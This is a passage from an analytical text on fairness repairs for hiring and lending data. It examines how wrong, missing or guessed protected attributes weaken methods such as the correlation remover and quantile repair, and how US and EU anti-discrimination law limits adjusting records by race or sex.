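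Protecting against such changes can greatly reduce accuracy. In the same paper's tests on other datasets, a method called Shifty achieved low unfairness, but its accuracy was close to 50% on COMPAS and up to 30 percentage points below an ordinary model's on Adult.

Islam and colleagues, Angelozzi and Arcolezi, and Roh and colleagues did not test the correlation remover, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues deleted correlated features instead of adjusting them. Kenfack and colleagues tested the remover on American Community Survey data, but only within one state and year. The predictions about how it handles feature errors and changed populations therefore rest on arithmetic, which is reliable for group averages but not for predicting how a nonlinear downstream model will behave. Researchers could easily use the survey for a direct test by fitting the remover in one state or year, applying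 it in another, and measuring the remaining gaps in both the features and the predictions.

### Checking and refitting a repair

An employer that knows each applicant's group can check whether a feature repair is outdated without waiting for outcomes, by comparing the groups' averages on the repaired features as new applications arrive. With 50 new applicants per group and a standard deviation of 3 years, a remaining gap of 2 years is more than three times the typical sampling error, so it probably reflects a real change. A gap of 0.5 years could easily be chance. The employer would need about 290 applicants per group for a gap that small to be twice the typical error.

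The employer should also compare selection rates at a fixed cutoff, because the downstream model may respond to differences that feature averages don't show. For an ordinary model on one version of Adult, Parikh and colleagues report a gap in selection rates of 40 points at a cutoff of 0.22 and 24 points at 0.5. If the cutoff varied between comparisons, a difference like this could be mistaken for a change in the population.

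Refitting the repair to recent applicants removes the outdated adjustment but adds new sampling error. If the old fit used thousands of people and the new one would use 50 per group, refitting helps only if the true gap has probably changed by more than about 0.6 years. AIF360's version of quantile repair refits for every batch, whether or not the population has changed.

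## A protected attribute that is wrong, missing or guessed

The correlation remover and quantile repair use S both to fit the repair and to apply it to each person. The examples so far assume that the recorded S is correct. But people tick the wrong box or leave the question blank, and many organisations guess S from other information because law or custom stops them from asking.

### How much correlation survives random errors

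Let R be the recorded group and S the true group. Suppose that within each true group, recording errors are unrelated to the features, so experienced members of group A are as likely as inexperienced ones to be recorded as members of group B.

A correlation remover that uses R for both fitting and application gives each person the value

x′ = x − b_R(R − R̄), where b_R = Cov(X, R) / Var(R)

The covariance between the new values and the true S is then

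Cov(x′, S) = Cov(X, S) − Cov(X, R) × Cov(R, S) / Var(R)

Because the errors are random within each group, X is related to R only through S. This means that Cov(X, R) equals the true slope *b* times Cov(R, S). Substituting this, and writing *r* for the correlation between R and S, gives

Cov(x′, S) = (1 − r²) × Cov(X, S)

If the groups are equally large and a share *e* of each group has the wrong label, *r* is 1 − 2e:

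| Wrong labels | Correlation between true and recorded S | Covariance that survives full repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 64% |

For small error rates, the surviving share is almost four times the error rate. Each wrong label counts double because it removes a person from one group and adds them to the other. This doubling happens twice, once when the employer estimates the gap and again when they apply the correction.

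### Errors at fitting and errors at application

The group labels used to fit a repair can have different errors from those used to apply it. An employer might fit a repair to old personnel files with unreliable labels, then ask new applicants to state their own group. Another might fit it to a careful survey, then rely on a receptionist's guess at each applicant's group.

Suppose that group A averages 4 years of experience and group B averages 8, as in the earlier example, and that 10% of the labels in each recorded group are wrong. Then 10% of the people recorded in group A belong to group B, so recorded group A averages 4.4 years, and recorded group B averages 7.6. The fitted slope is 3.2 instead of 4.

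| Stage with wrong labels | Slope | True averages after repair, A and B | Gap that remains | New value for a member of A with 6 years: right label, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 8, none |
| Fitting only | 3.2 | 5.6 and 6.4 | 0.8 years (20%) | 7.6, none |
| Application only | 4 | 5.6 and 6.4 | 0.8 years (20%) | 8 and 4 |
| Both | 3.2 | 5.28 and 6.72 | 1.44 years (36%) | 7.6 and 4.4 |

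Wrong labels during fitting weaken the repair for everyone, just as lowering alpha to 0.8 would. Wrong labels when the repair is applied leave the same average gap but concentrate the harm on the people who are mislabelled. For example, a member of group A with 6 years of experience should gain two years but loses two instead, and so ends up with the same repaired value as a correctly labelled member of group A with 2 years. A wrong label always shifts a person's repaired value by the full slope, whatever the sizes of the groups.

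Fitting the repair on wrong group labels leaves more of the gap when one group is small. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and 10% of all group labels are wrong, half of the people recorded in group B belong to group A. Full repair then leaves 51% of the gap if only the labels used to fit the repair are wrong, 20% if only the labels used to apply it are wrong, and 61% if both are.

A missing protected attribute does less harm than a wrong one. If 10% of people in each group give no answer and the employer leaves their feature values unchanged, 10% of the gap between groups survives, compared with 20% if the same share were recorded wrongly. This assumes that people who decline to answer resemble the rest of their group.

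### Wrong labels in quantile repair

Quantile repair can move a mislabelled person much further. In the earlier test-score example, a man who scored 500 should get 625, but if the college records him as a woman, he gets 437.5. A woman who scored 550 should get 475, but she gets 700 if the college records her as a man.

Suppose the college fits the repair correctly but then mislabels 10% of applicants. At a cutoff of 625, it admits 9.0% of women and 2.0% of men, for a ratio of 0.23, and more than three-quarters of the women it admits are mislabeled. At a cutoff of 475, the rates are 54% and 45%, for a ratio of 0.83. As with noisy scores, the ratio is worse when the college is more selective. The repair still helps at the higher cutoff, where the college would otherwise admit 23% of women and almost no men.

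### Guessing race from names and addresses

Random errors are the simplest case. Guesses are different, because the information behind a guess is often related to the features too.

The standard method for estimating a person's race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. For each race, it multiplies the share of people with the person's surname who belong to that race by the share of that race's population who live in the person's neighbourhood. It then rescales the products to add up to 1. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race.

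Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. If someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood whose share of the white population is four times its share of the Black population, BISG gives a 27% probability that they are Black. If the ratio is reversed, the probability is 86%. An analyst who picks the more likely race would therefore label the same person white in one neighbourhood and Black in the other.

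Neighbourhood is also related to income, so BISG's errors vary with income too. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared BISG's guesses with the race North Carolina voters reported. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. The language model Gemini 3 Flash, which also used first names, showed no statistically significant trend in accuracy with local income for Black voters, but it became less accurate for Hispanic voters as local income rose.

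*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) confirms the pattern for BISG. In its tests, language models nearly halved the link between neighbourhood and error for Black voters in three states, but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the generic starting guess that BISG uses for surnames missing from the census list. Replacing it with a guess based on the name itself made the errors much less dependent on income.

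### Why a guessed attribute can cause too much repair

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how guessing people's groups can exaggerate a disparity. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. If an analyst guesses each person's group from their neighbourhood, the gap appears to be 100 points.

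The same thing can happen to a feature. Suppose everyone in the rich neighbourhood earns $80,000 and everyone in the poor one earns $30,000. The advantaged group averages $65,000 and the disadvantaged group $45,000, a gap of $20,000, but the gap between the guessed groups is $50,000. If the lender fits the correlation remover to the guesses and then applies it using applicants' true groups, the advantaged group averages $40,000 and the disadvantaged group $70,000, a $30,000 gap in the other direction. If the lender uses guesses at both stages, everyone gets an income of $55,000, which removes the gap but also all the information about income.

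In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) provide real figures for the same regression step. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then guessed each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. About 74% of the people it labelled Black were Black, but it labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly and labelled 32% of them white.

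The gap between Black and white voters' premiums was $2.66 a month using reported race and $3.42 using guessed race. Wrong guesses mix the two groups, which on its own would have narrowed the gap. To isolate that effect, the researchers gave each voter the average premium for their reported race, and the gap between the guessed groups fell to $1.71. With actual premiums the gap widened because the guesses and the premiums both depended on ZIP code, and this outweighed the effect of mixing.

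Xin and colleagues were auditing prices, not repairing features, but their figures show what the correlation remover would do if premiums were a feature. The table gives the remaining gap after full repair, with a minus sign where white voters would have the higher average:

| Use of guessed race | If errors were unrelated to premiums | With the actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting only | $0.94 | −$0.77 |
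| Fitting and application | $1.66 | $0.65 |

With the same labels, the repair does too much in one case and too little in the other. Whether guessing race widens or narrows the apparent gap also varies by group. For Hispanic voters, guessing reduced the gap with white voters from $3.55 to $3.32. For Black voters, the gap was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74) after adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment.

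### Checking a repair with the same labels

An employer who fits, applies and checks the repair with the same recorded labels will always find that it worked. In the experience example with 10% errors at both stages, the recorded groups average 4.4 and 7.6 years before repair and 6 years each afterwards, but the true groups' averages still differ by 1.44 years. The check misses this gap because the method sets the covariance with R to zero whether or not R is accurate.

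If the employer fits the repair to correct labels but applies it with wrong ones, the check can show the gap in the wrong direction. Recorded group A then averages 6.4 years and recorded group B 5.6, so group B appears to be 0.8 years behind when it is actually 0.8 years ahead. Refitting the repair to the recorded groups would close the apparent gap but widen the true one to 1.44 years.

The same problem affects checks on decisions. *ℓBISG* (2026) proves that assigning everyone their most likely race shrinks the measured disparity within a single area in proportion to the misclassification rate, if names are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race in that area. Comparisons across areas can have the opposite bias, as in the example from Chen and colleagues. According to *STRATA* (2025), research on small-business lending found that errors in guessed race biased measured gaps in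 loan approval by up to 43%.

Predicting S with high accuracy does not settle which bias dominates. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (Wang and Singh, 2025) describes earlier work in which several models predicted S with 82% to 85% accuracy, but differences in whom they misclassified still affected the measured fairness.

### Experiments with noisy and guessed attributes

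Wang and Singh also ran the most relevant experiment, because it includes quantile repair and measures the results against the true values of S. They compared six fairness methods on COMPAS, with race as S, and on credit card records for 30,000 people, with gender as S. They simulated 11 levels of accuracy in S, from 0% to 100%, with errors either spread evenly or concentrated in one group. They then used a random forest to predict the outcome.

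Quantile repair, which used the simulated labels for both the training and test records, worked best when the labels were all right or all wrong, since swapping every label only renames the groups. It worked worst near 50% accuracy, where the labels contain no information about group membership. The formula 1 − r² has the same symmetry.

Their third dataset contained tweets by 736 American politicians. The task was to predict each politician's party, and three existing models guessed their gender from tweets or images. These models correctly identified 83% to 88% of men but only 57% to 68% of women. Without a fairness method, the disparate impact ratio was 0.52. The results for four of the methods were:

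| Method | Ratio with true gender | Ratio with guessed gender | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile repair | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.68 | 47% to 50% |
| Reweighing | 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.72 | 45% to 51% |
| Fairness constraint during training | 0.89 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 54% to 57% |
| Group-specific cutoffs | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.71 | 44% to 46% |

Using guessed gender was better than no intervention, but no method reached 0.8 with it. Wang and Singh call quantile repair the least sensitive method because its results across the three datasets changed least when accuracy fell to 75%. On the politician data, however, its results had the least room to fall, since it was the weakest of the six methods with true gender. It was also at or near the bottom with guessed gender. The test set contained only about 147 people, so small differences between methods mean little.

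Wang and Singh recommend using a guessed attribute only if it is at least 75% accurate, and suggest quantile repair when accuracy is near that level. The correlation remover would work poorly at 75% accuracy, leaving three-quarters of the original covariance if the groups are equal in size and errors are random at both stages.

In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) tested a wider range of methods, but none that repairs individual features. They trained 14 classifiers on four datasets, flipped people's recorded sex with a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, and repeated each test ten times. They used people's true sex to measure fairness, which they defined as the average of the gaps between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates. Reweighing and one method that adds a fairness constraint during training did consistently well.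 Methods designed for noisy attributes did not consistently beat them.

That is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. When the flipping probability is 0.5, recorded sex carries no information about true sex, so a method that relies on it can correct a real disparity only by chance. If predictions still look fair at that point, there was probably little disparity to correct, and on two of the four datasets even the ordinary models had roughly equal error rates. The fairness measure can also miss disparities, because a 10-point gap in one direction cancels a 10-point gap in the other.

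### Deliberately randomised answers

Some errors in S are intentional. Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own answer before sending it, so nobody else holds the true one. The privacy condition is the same as for artificial records, except that it compares a person's possible true groups instead of two datasets.

The simplest way to meet it is randomised response. Each person reports their true group with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the other group otherwise. With equal groups, the formula for random errors gives the effect on the correlation remover:

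| Privacy budget ε | True answers | Covariance that survives full repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% |

The ordinary repair therefore fails under strong privacy. But these errors have two advantages over those in guessed attributes. They are unrelated to the features by design, and the analyst knows their exact rate.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, treat the randomisation itself as a fairness method. For a given ε, they look for the probabilities that make the gap in outcome rates between the reported groups as small as possible. For two groups, the best choice is for members of the larger group to report truthfully half the time, and members of the smaller group with probability

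1 − e^(−ε) / 2

In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, the gap between men's and women's high-income rates is 19.7 points. At ε = 1, randomised response would reduce the gap between the reported groups to about 8.3 points, and the optimal rule would reduce it to about 5.8. The true gap would stay the same because nobody's income changes.

Randomisation can still make a model fairer if S is one of its inputs, because a noisy S is less useful for prediction. The researchers trained boosted trees on randomised records and tested them on the original ones. On data about law students, with gender as S, their rule nearly halved the gaps in selection rates and true-positive rates, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on the true S. On COMPAS, the gap in selection rates was 24.3 points with their rule and 26.8 points with a method of equal accuracy that adjusts a trained model's predictions.

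These comparisons don't show whether randomising S works better than deleting it. Proxies also remain as informative as before. The optimal rule is a poor source of labels for a feature repair because it is designed to hide the differences that the repair must measure. With Adult's group sizes and ε = 1, the correlation remover would leave 91% of the covariance under the optimal rule and 81% under randomised response.

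### Correcting the fit

An employer can avoid fitting on wrong values of S by verifying S for a small sample and using only those people, but this increases sampling error. If experience has a standard deviation of 3 years within each group, a sample of about 28 people per group estimates the difference between the group means with a typical error of 0.8 years. That is the same as the error from having 10% of labels wrong in a very large dataset. A larger verified sample is usually better than the flawed records.

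If the errors are random and the employer knows how common they are, it can keep the full dataset and correct the slope. With 10% errors and equal groups, the recorded gap is 80% of the true one, so dividing 3.2 by 0.8 recovers the true gap of 4 years. If the labels will also contain these errors when the repair is applied, the employer can divide by 0.8 again and use a slope of 5. Both true groups then average 6 years. But the repair now moves people with wrong labels 2.5 years in the wrong direction, and a check on the recorded groups shows a 1.8-year gap even though the true groups' averages match.

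*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) similarly uses group-level error rates to correct an audit. The correction assumes that everyone in a guessed group is equally likely to have the wrong label. When that is false, it can move the estimate further from the truth. In the insurance data, mixing alone would shrink the gap between Black and white voters to about 64% of its true size. Dividing the guessed gap of $3.42 by 0.64 gives about $5.30, twice the true gap.

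*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) offers a correction for errors that are related to outcomes. The method uses surnames, and assumes that they are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, differences in outcome between people with different surnames in the same place can be used to estimate differences between races. In North Carolina voter data, the method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. It could also improve the estimate of a feature gap, but it does not identify any individual's race, so the employer would still need race labels to apply the repair.

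Another option is to use the guessed probabilities themselves instead of turning them into labels. If the probabilities are accurate and the employer uses them at both stages, the covariance that survives is

the average covariance of X and S among people with the same name and address

This is zero if the feature differs between races only because it differs between names and places. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for using probabilities to measure disparities in decisions. But the repair may remove most of the feature's information about people's neighbourhoods, as in the example where everyone's income became $55,000.

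If the error rate itself is uncertain, the employer can plan for the worst case. If the rate lies between 5% and 15%, a recorded gap of 3.2 years means a true gap of between 3.6 and 4.6 years. A slope of about 4.1 then leaves a gap of at most half a year in either direction when the application labels are correct. Robust optimisation applies the same idea to training a model, by requiring it to be fair for every possible set of true groups close enough to the recorded ones. Guarding against so many possibilities can reduce accuracy, and both robust methods had poor accuracy in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues.

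### Avoiding S at the decision stage

LEACE, which needs S only for fitting, produces the same features whether S is recorded correctly or with random errors, provided the sample is large enough. Random errors shrink the gaps between the recorded groups' averages by the same factor on every feature, so the correlation remover subtracts too little. LEACE removes the whole direction along which the averages differ, and shrinking the gaps equally doesn't change that direction. LEACE loses this advantage if the errors are related to the features, because such errors can change the direction.

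Kenfack and colleagues, working with tabular foundation models, used a fifth of their data to train a classifier that predicts S, then kept only the examples whose group it could not confidently predict. The method does not need S for the rest of the data or for new people. They report that it consistently improved fairness with a small loss of accuracy.

Some methods never use S. Adversarially reweighted learning finds regions of the data where a model makes many errors and gives the people there more weight in training, on the theory that they often belong to disadvantaged groups. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on four datasets, and on three of them it was about as fair as methods that use S. However, the people it finds may not belong to the group an employer is worried about.

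Even these methods need some verified values of S to check the results. Suppose an employer selects 30% of one group and 24% of another, which puts the ratio exactly at the 80% line. The employer would need about 440 people with verified S in each group for that 6-point gap to be twice its typical sampling error.

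## Legal limits on adjusting records by group

The correlation remover and quantile repair change a person's values according to their group. In the earlier example, an applicant with 6 years of experience has a repaired value of 8 if they are in group A and 4 if they are in group B. An employer who hires everyone above 7 would hire the applicant from group A and reject the one from group B, although their original records differ only in S.

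In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected trait. It requires intent, but not ill will. The Civil Rights Act bans both disparate treatment and disparate impact, so an employer trying to avoid one violation can commit the other. Feldman and colleagues assume that an employer may not use the protected trait, S, in its decisions, although their repair does use it. They say the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci* creates a "circularity" that any repair has to address.

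### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. Under the city's rules, ten people were eligible for the eight vacancies, and all ten were white. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued.

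The firefighters won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). A lower court had reasoned that the city treated everyone alike because it discarded everyone's results. The majority disagreed because the city had acted on the race of the top scorers, however good its intentions. An employer may act on race in this way only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

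Failing the 80% rule is not enough to meet that standard. The ratios of minority to white pass rates on the two exams ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, and the Court agreed that the disparity was significant. But an employer is liable only if its test is unrelated to the job, or if it refuses an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. New Haven lacked strong evidence of either. An employer who wants to defend a feature repair on this ground therefore needs to know whether the original features predict job performance. Feldman and colleagues' certification test does not show this, because it measures only how well the features predict S.

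The Court left employers more freedom before anyone takes a test, when they may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. The majority described without criticism how New Haven's consultants had oversampled minority firefighters when they studied the job, so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress had already banned one kind of repair in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, covers employment-related tests used to select people for jobs or promotions. It forbids employers to do any of the following on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin:

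- adjust the scores
- use different cutoffs
- alter the results in any other way

The ban was a response to within-group norming, which replaced a job-seeker's score with their percentile rank among people of the same race. Quantile repair does nearly the same thing, but then converts the rank back into a score. An employer who applied it to a hiring test would violate the provision. Partial repair would also violate it, because the provision has no exemption for small adjustments.

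The ban on different cutoffs also rules out the main alternative to repairing the data, which is to set a separate cutoff for each group. That approach did at least as well as every other fairness method in Cruz and Hardt's tests. The two approaches can select the same people. For example, selecting everyone with more than 7 years of repaired experience can mean selecting members of group A with more than 5 actual years and members of group B with more than 9.

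The ban applies less clearly to features that are not test scores, such as years of experience, because the provision does not define "test". A court could decide that an application form is not a test, or that a model that scores applicants is itself a test. Even if the ban does not apply, the general prohibition on disparate treatment does. A plaintiff can establish a violation by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor among several, and business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

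Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline that draws on work by the psychologists Paul Sackett and Steffanie Wilk, gives a narrower reading of the ban, as aimed at adjustments made solely to eliminate adverse impact. Under this reading, an employer may take group membership into account if doing so makes a test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. That could protect a correction for a test that understates one group's ability. It would not protect the ordinary correlation remover, which removes every average difference whether or not the difference is real. The provision contains no exception for accuracy, so relying on this reading is risky.

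### What legal scholars disagree about

In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warn that courts will probably regard many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They see a serious risk that these methods violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which limits government use of racial classifications. That risk grew in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A college that adjusted applicants' test scores by race would now be in a very weak legal position.

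Pauline Kim takes a more permissive view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that being aware of race while building a model is not automatically disparate treatment and that employers can lawfully take many steps to remove bias. New Haven discarded test results that people had studied for and were entitled to rely on, whereas an employer who revises a model before using it takes away nothing comparable, because no applicant has a right to be judged by the earlier version.

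Jason Bent offers a different defence in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020). Bent accepts that some methods classify people by race but argues that the law on voluntary affirmative action can permit them. This defence has become harder to use since the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action. According to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, voluntary plans remain legal, but employers can no longer rely on the guidelines as a safe harbour.

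Much of the disagreement depends on when a method uses S. Kim's argument is strongest when S influences only the design of a model that then applies the same formula to everyone. It is much weaker for the correlation remover and quantile repair, which in their usual form also use S for each new applicant. Fixing the formula in advance does not distinguish these methods from within-group norming, which also used a formula fixed in advance.

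Using S only during design still carries some legal risk. New Haven also applied one rule to everyone, and it lost because of its reason for choosing that rule. The Court's approval of fair test design suggests that using S at this stage may be lawful, but the Court did not define precisely how such design differs from what New Haven did.

### US federal policy in late 2026

Since 2025, the federal government has moved against disparate impact liability itself. Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, directed agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center explains. The largest step in employment law came on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the guidelines that contain the 80% rule, is unconstitutional. According to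 the Justice Department's summary, the office mainly objected that the guidelines made employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race.

Other agencies have made similar changes:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
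- The Education Department now treats school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, reports Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal for review that would withdraw the agency's selection guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's regulatory agenda, as described by the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

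The disparate impact provision is still in the Civil Rights Act, and only Congress can repeal it or a court can strike it down. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still sue. State-law claims also survive. In Illinois, for example, a law in effect since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

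The Supreme Court has not decided the constitutional question. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In a reply to the Justice Department's opinion, Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the department's Office of Legal Counsel misunderstands both the statute and how the standard of proof works, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

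These changes make federal agencies less likely to pursue an employer for a disparity it leaves alone, while adjusting records by race or sex is at least as risky as before. The *Ricci* defence requires strong evidence of disparate impact liability. If courts adopted the Justice Department's view, fewer disparities would create that liability, so employers could use the defence to justify fewer race-based repairs.

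### Collecting and using S in lending

In lending, the main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. The bureau's 2026 amendments, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, took effect on July 21 and removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate impact claims under the regulation. KPMG notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains.

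The legal publisher Mondaq points out that lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Civil rights and community groups are also challenging the new rule in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a suit filed in Massachusetts on October 29, the second against the rule.

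Even a lender that wants to repair its data may lack S. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include mortgage lenders, who must collect race, ethnicity and sex for government monitoring, and lenders testing their own compliance. For most credit cards and car loans, a lender therefore has to guess race from names and addresses, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

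Small-business lenders are slowly moving towards collecting more demographic data. In 2010, Congress ordered them to record whether a business applying for credit is owned by women or minorities, and the CFPB has set January 1, 2028, as the compliance date under a narrowed rule. The statute also requires lenders, where feasible, to keep these answers from the staff who decide on loans.

A lender that has S for monitoring does not necessarily have permission to use it in a decision. If the lender raised or lowered each applicant's recorded income according to race, it would be considering race when judging creditworthiness, which Regulation B forbids. Using the same data to compare approval rates carries much less legal risk.

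Employers may soon have less reason to keep such records too. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the requirement to file workforce demographic reports. Compiling these reports gives employers a reason to ask about demographics, although the reports contain only totals, not individual applicants' records, and so could not supply S for a repair.

### The EU: permission to process S, with conditions

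In Europe, the first legal limit is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an organisation repairing features by sex needs an ordinary legal basis for processing the data, but not a special exception.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act creates an exception for correcting bias. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, process special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet six conditions:

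- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider documents why the processing was necessary.

The correlation remover fits these conditions badly. Because its output can reveal everyone's group, sharing or keeping the repaired table may amount to sharing or keeping S. The duty to delete S is also easier to meet with methods that need S only once, for fitting, than with methods that need it for every future applicant.

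In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception beyond high-risk systems and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. It also proposed postponing the Act's high-risk obligations. Anyone relying on the exception should therefore check the consolidated text in force.

Even where the law permits processing S, it may still forbid treating people differently because of it. EU equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and it allows few justifications for the direct kind. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when accurate statistics supported the difference. The law does permit some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the same court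 rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. Automatically shifting the records of every member of a group is open to the same objection.

### Which methods remain usable

The choice of method therefore depends on the stage at which an organisation may use S:

| Permitted use of S | Methods available | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting and every decision | Correlation remover, quantile repair, sequential adjustment, joint transport | Highest risk of disparate treatment |
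| Fitting only | LEACE, CausalPre, LatentPre, or the correlation remover applied only to training data | Some group differences remain |
| Testing only | Removing features that are poor predictors but strong proxies, then comparing selection rates | No repair fitted to S |
| None | Adversarially reweighted learning, or deleting suspected proxies | No way to check the result by group |

The approach in the first row is hard to defend in US hiring and lending when S is race or sex. Much of the published evidence on feature repair comes from studies that use this approach, because researchers usually transform both the training and test records. Their results can therefore overstate how much fairness an organisation could lawfully achieve.

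The methods in the second row also differ in legal risk. LEACE does not require a new person's group as input, but it relies on a prediction of that group. A critic could call this prediction a deliberate proxy, and Mondaq advises lenders to watch for proxy discrimination as well as open disparate treatment.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley raised a similar objection in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). They studied methods that use S in training but not in decisions. In a simulated hiring problem where hair length was irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex, such a method favoured long hair. That helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, even though the method was supposed to help women.

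Transforming only the training data carries less of this risk when the downstream model is a linear regression, because two applicants with the same record get the same prediction, whatever their group. But in the earlier pay example, this method leaves the part of the pay gap that reflects experience, so the employer may still have to show that experience matters for the job.
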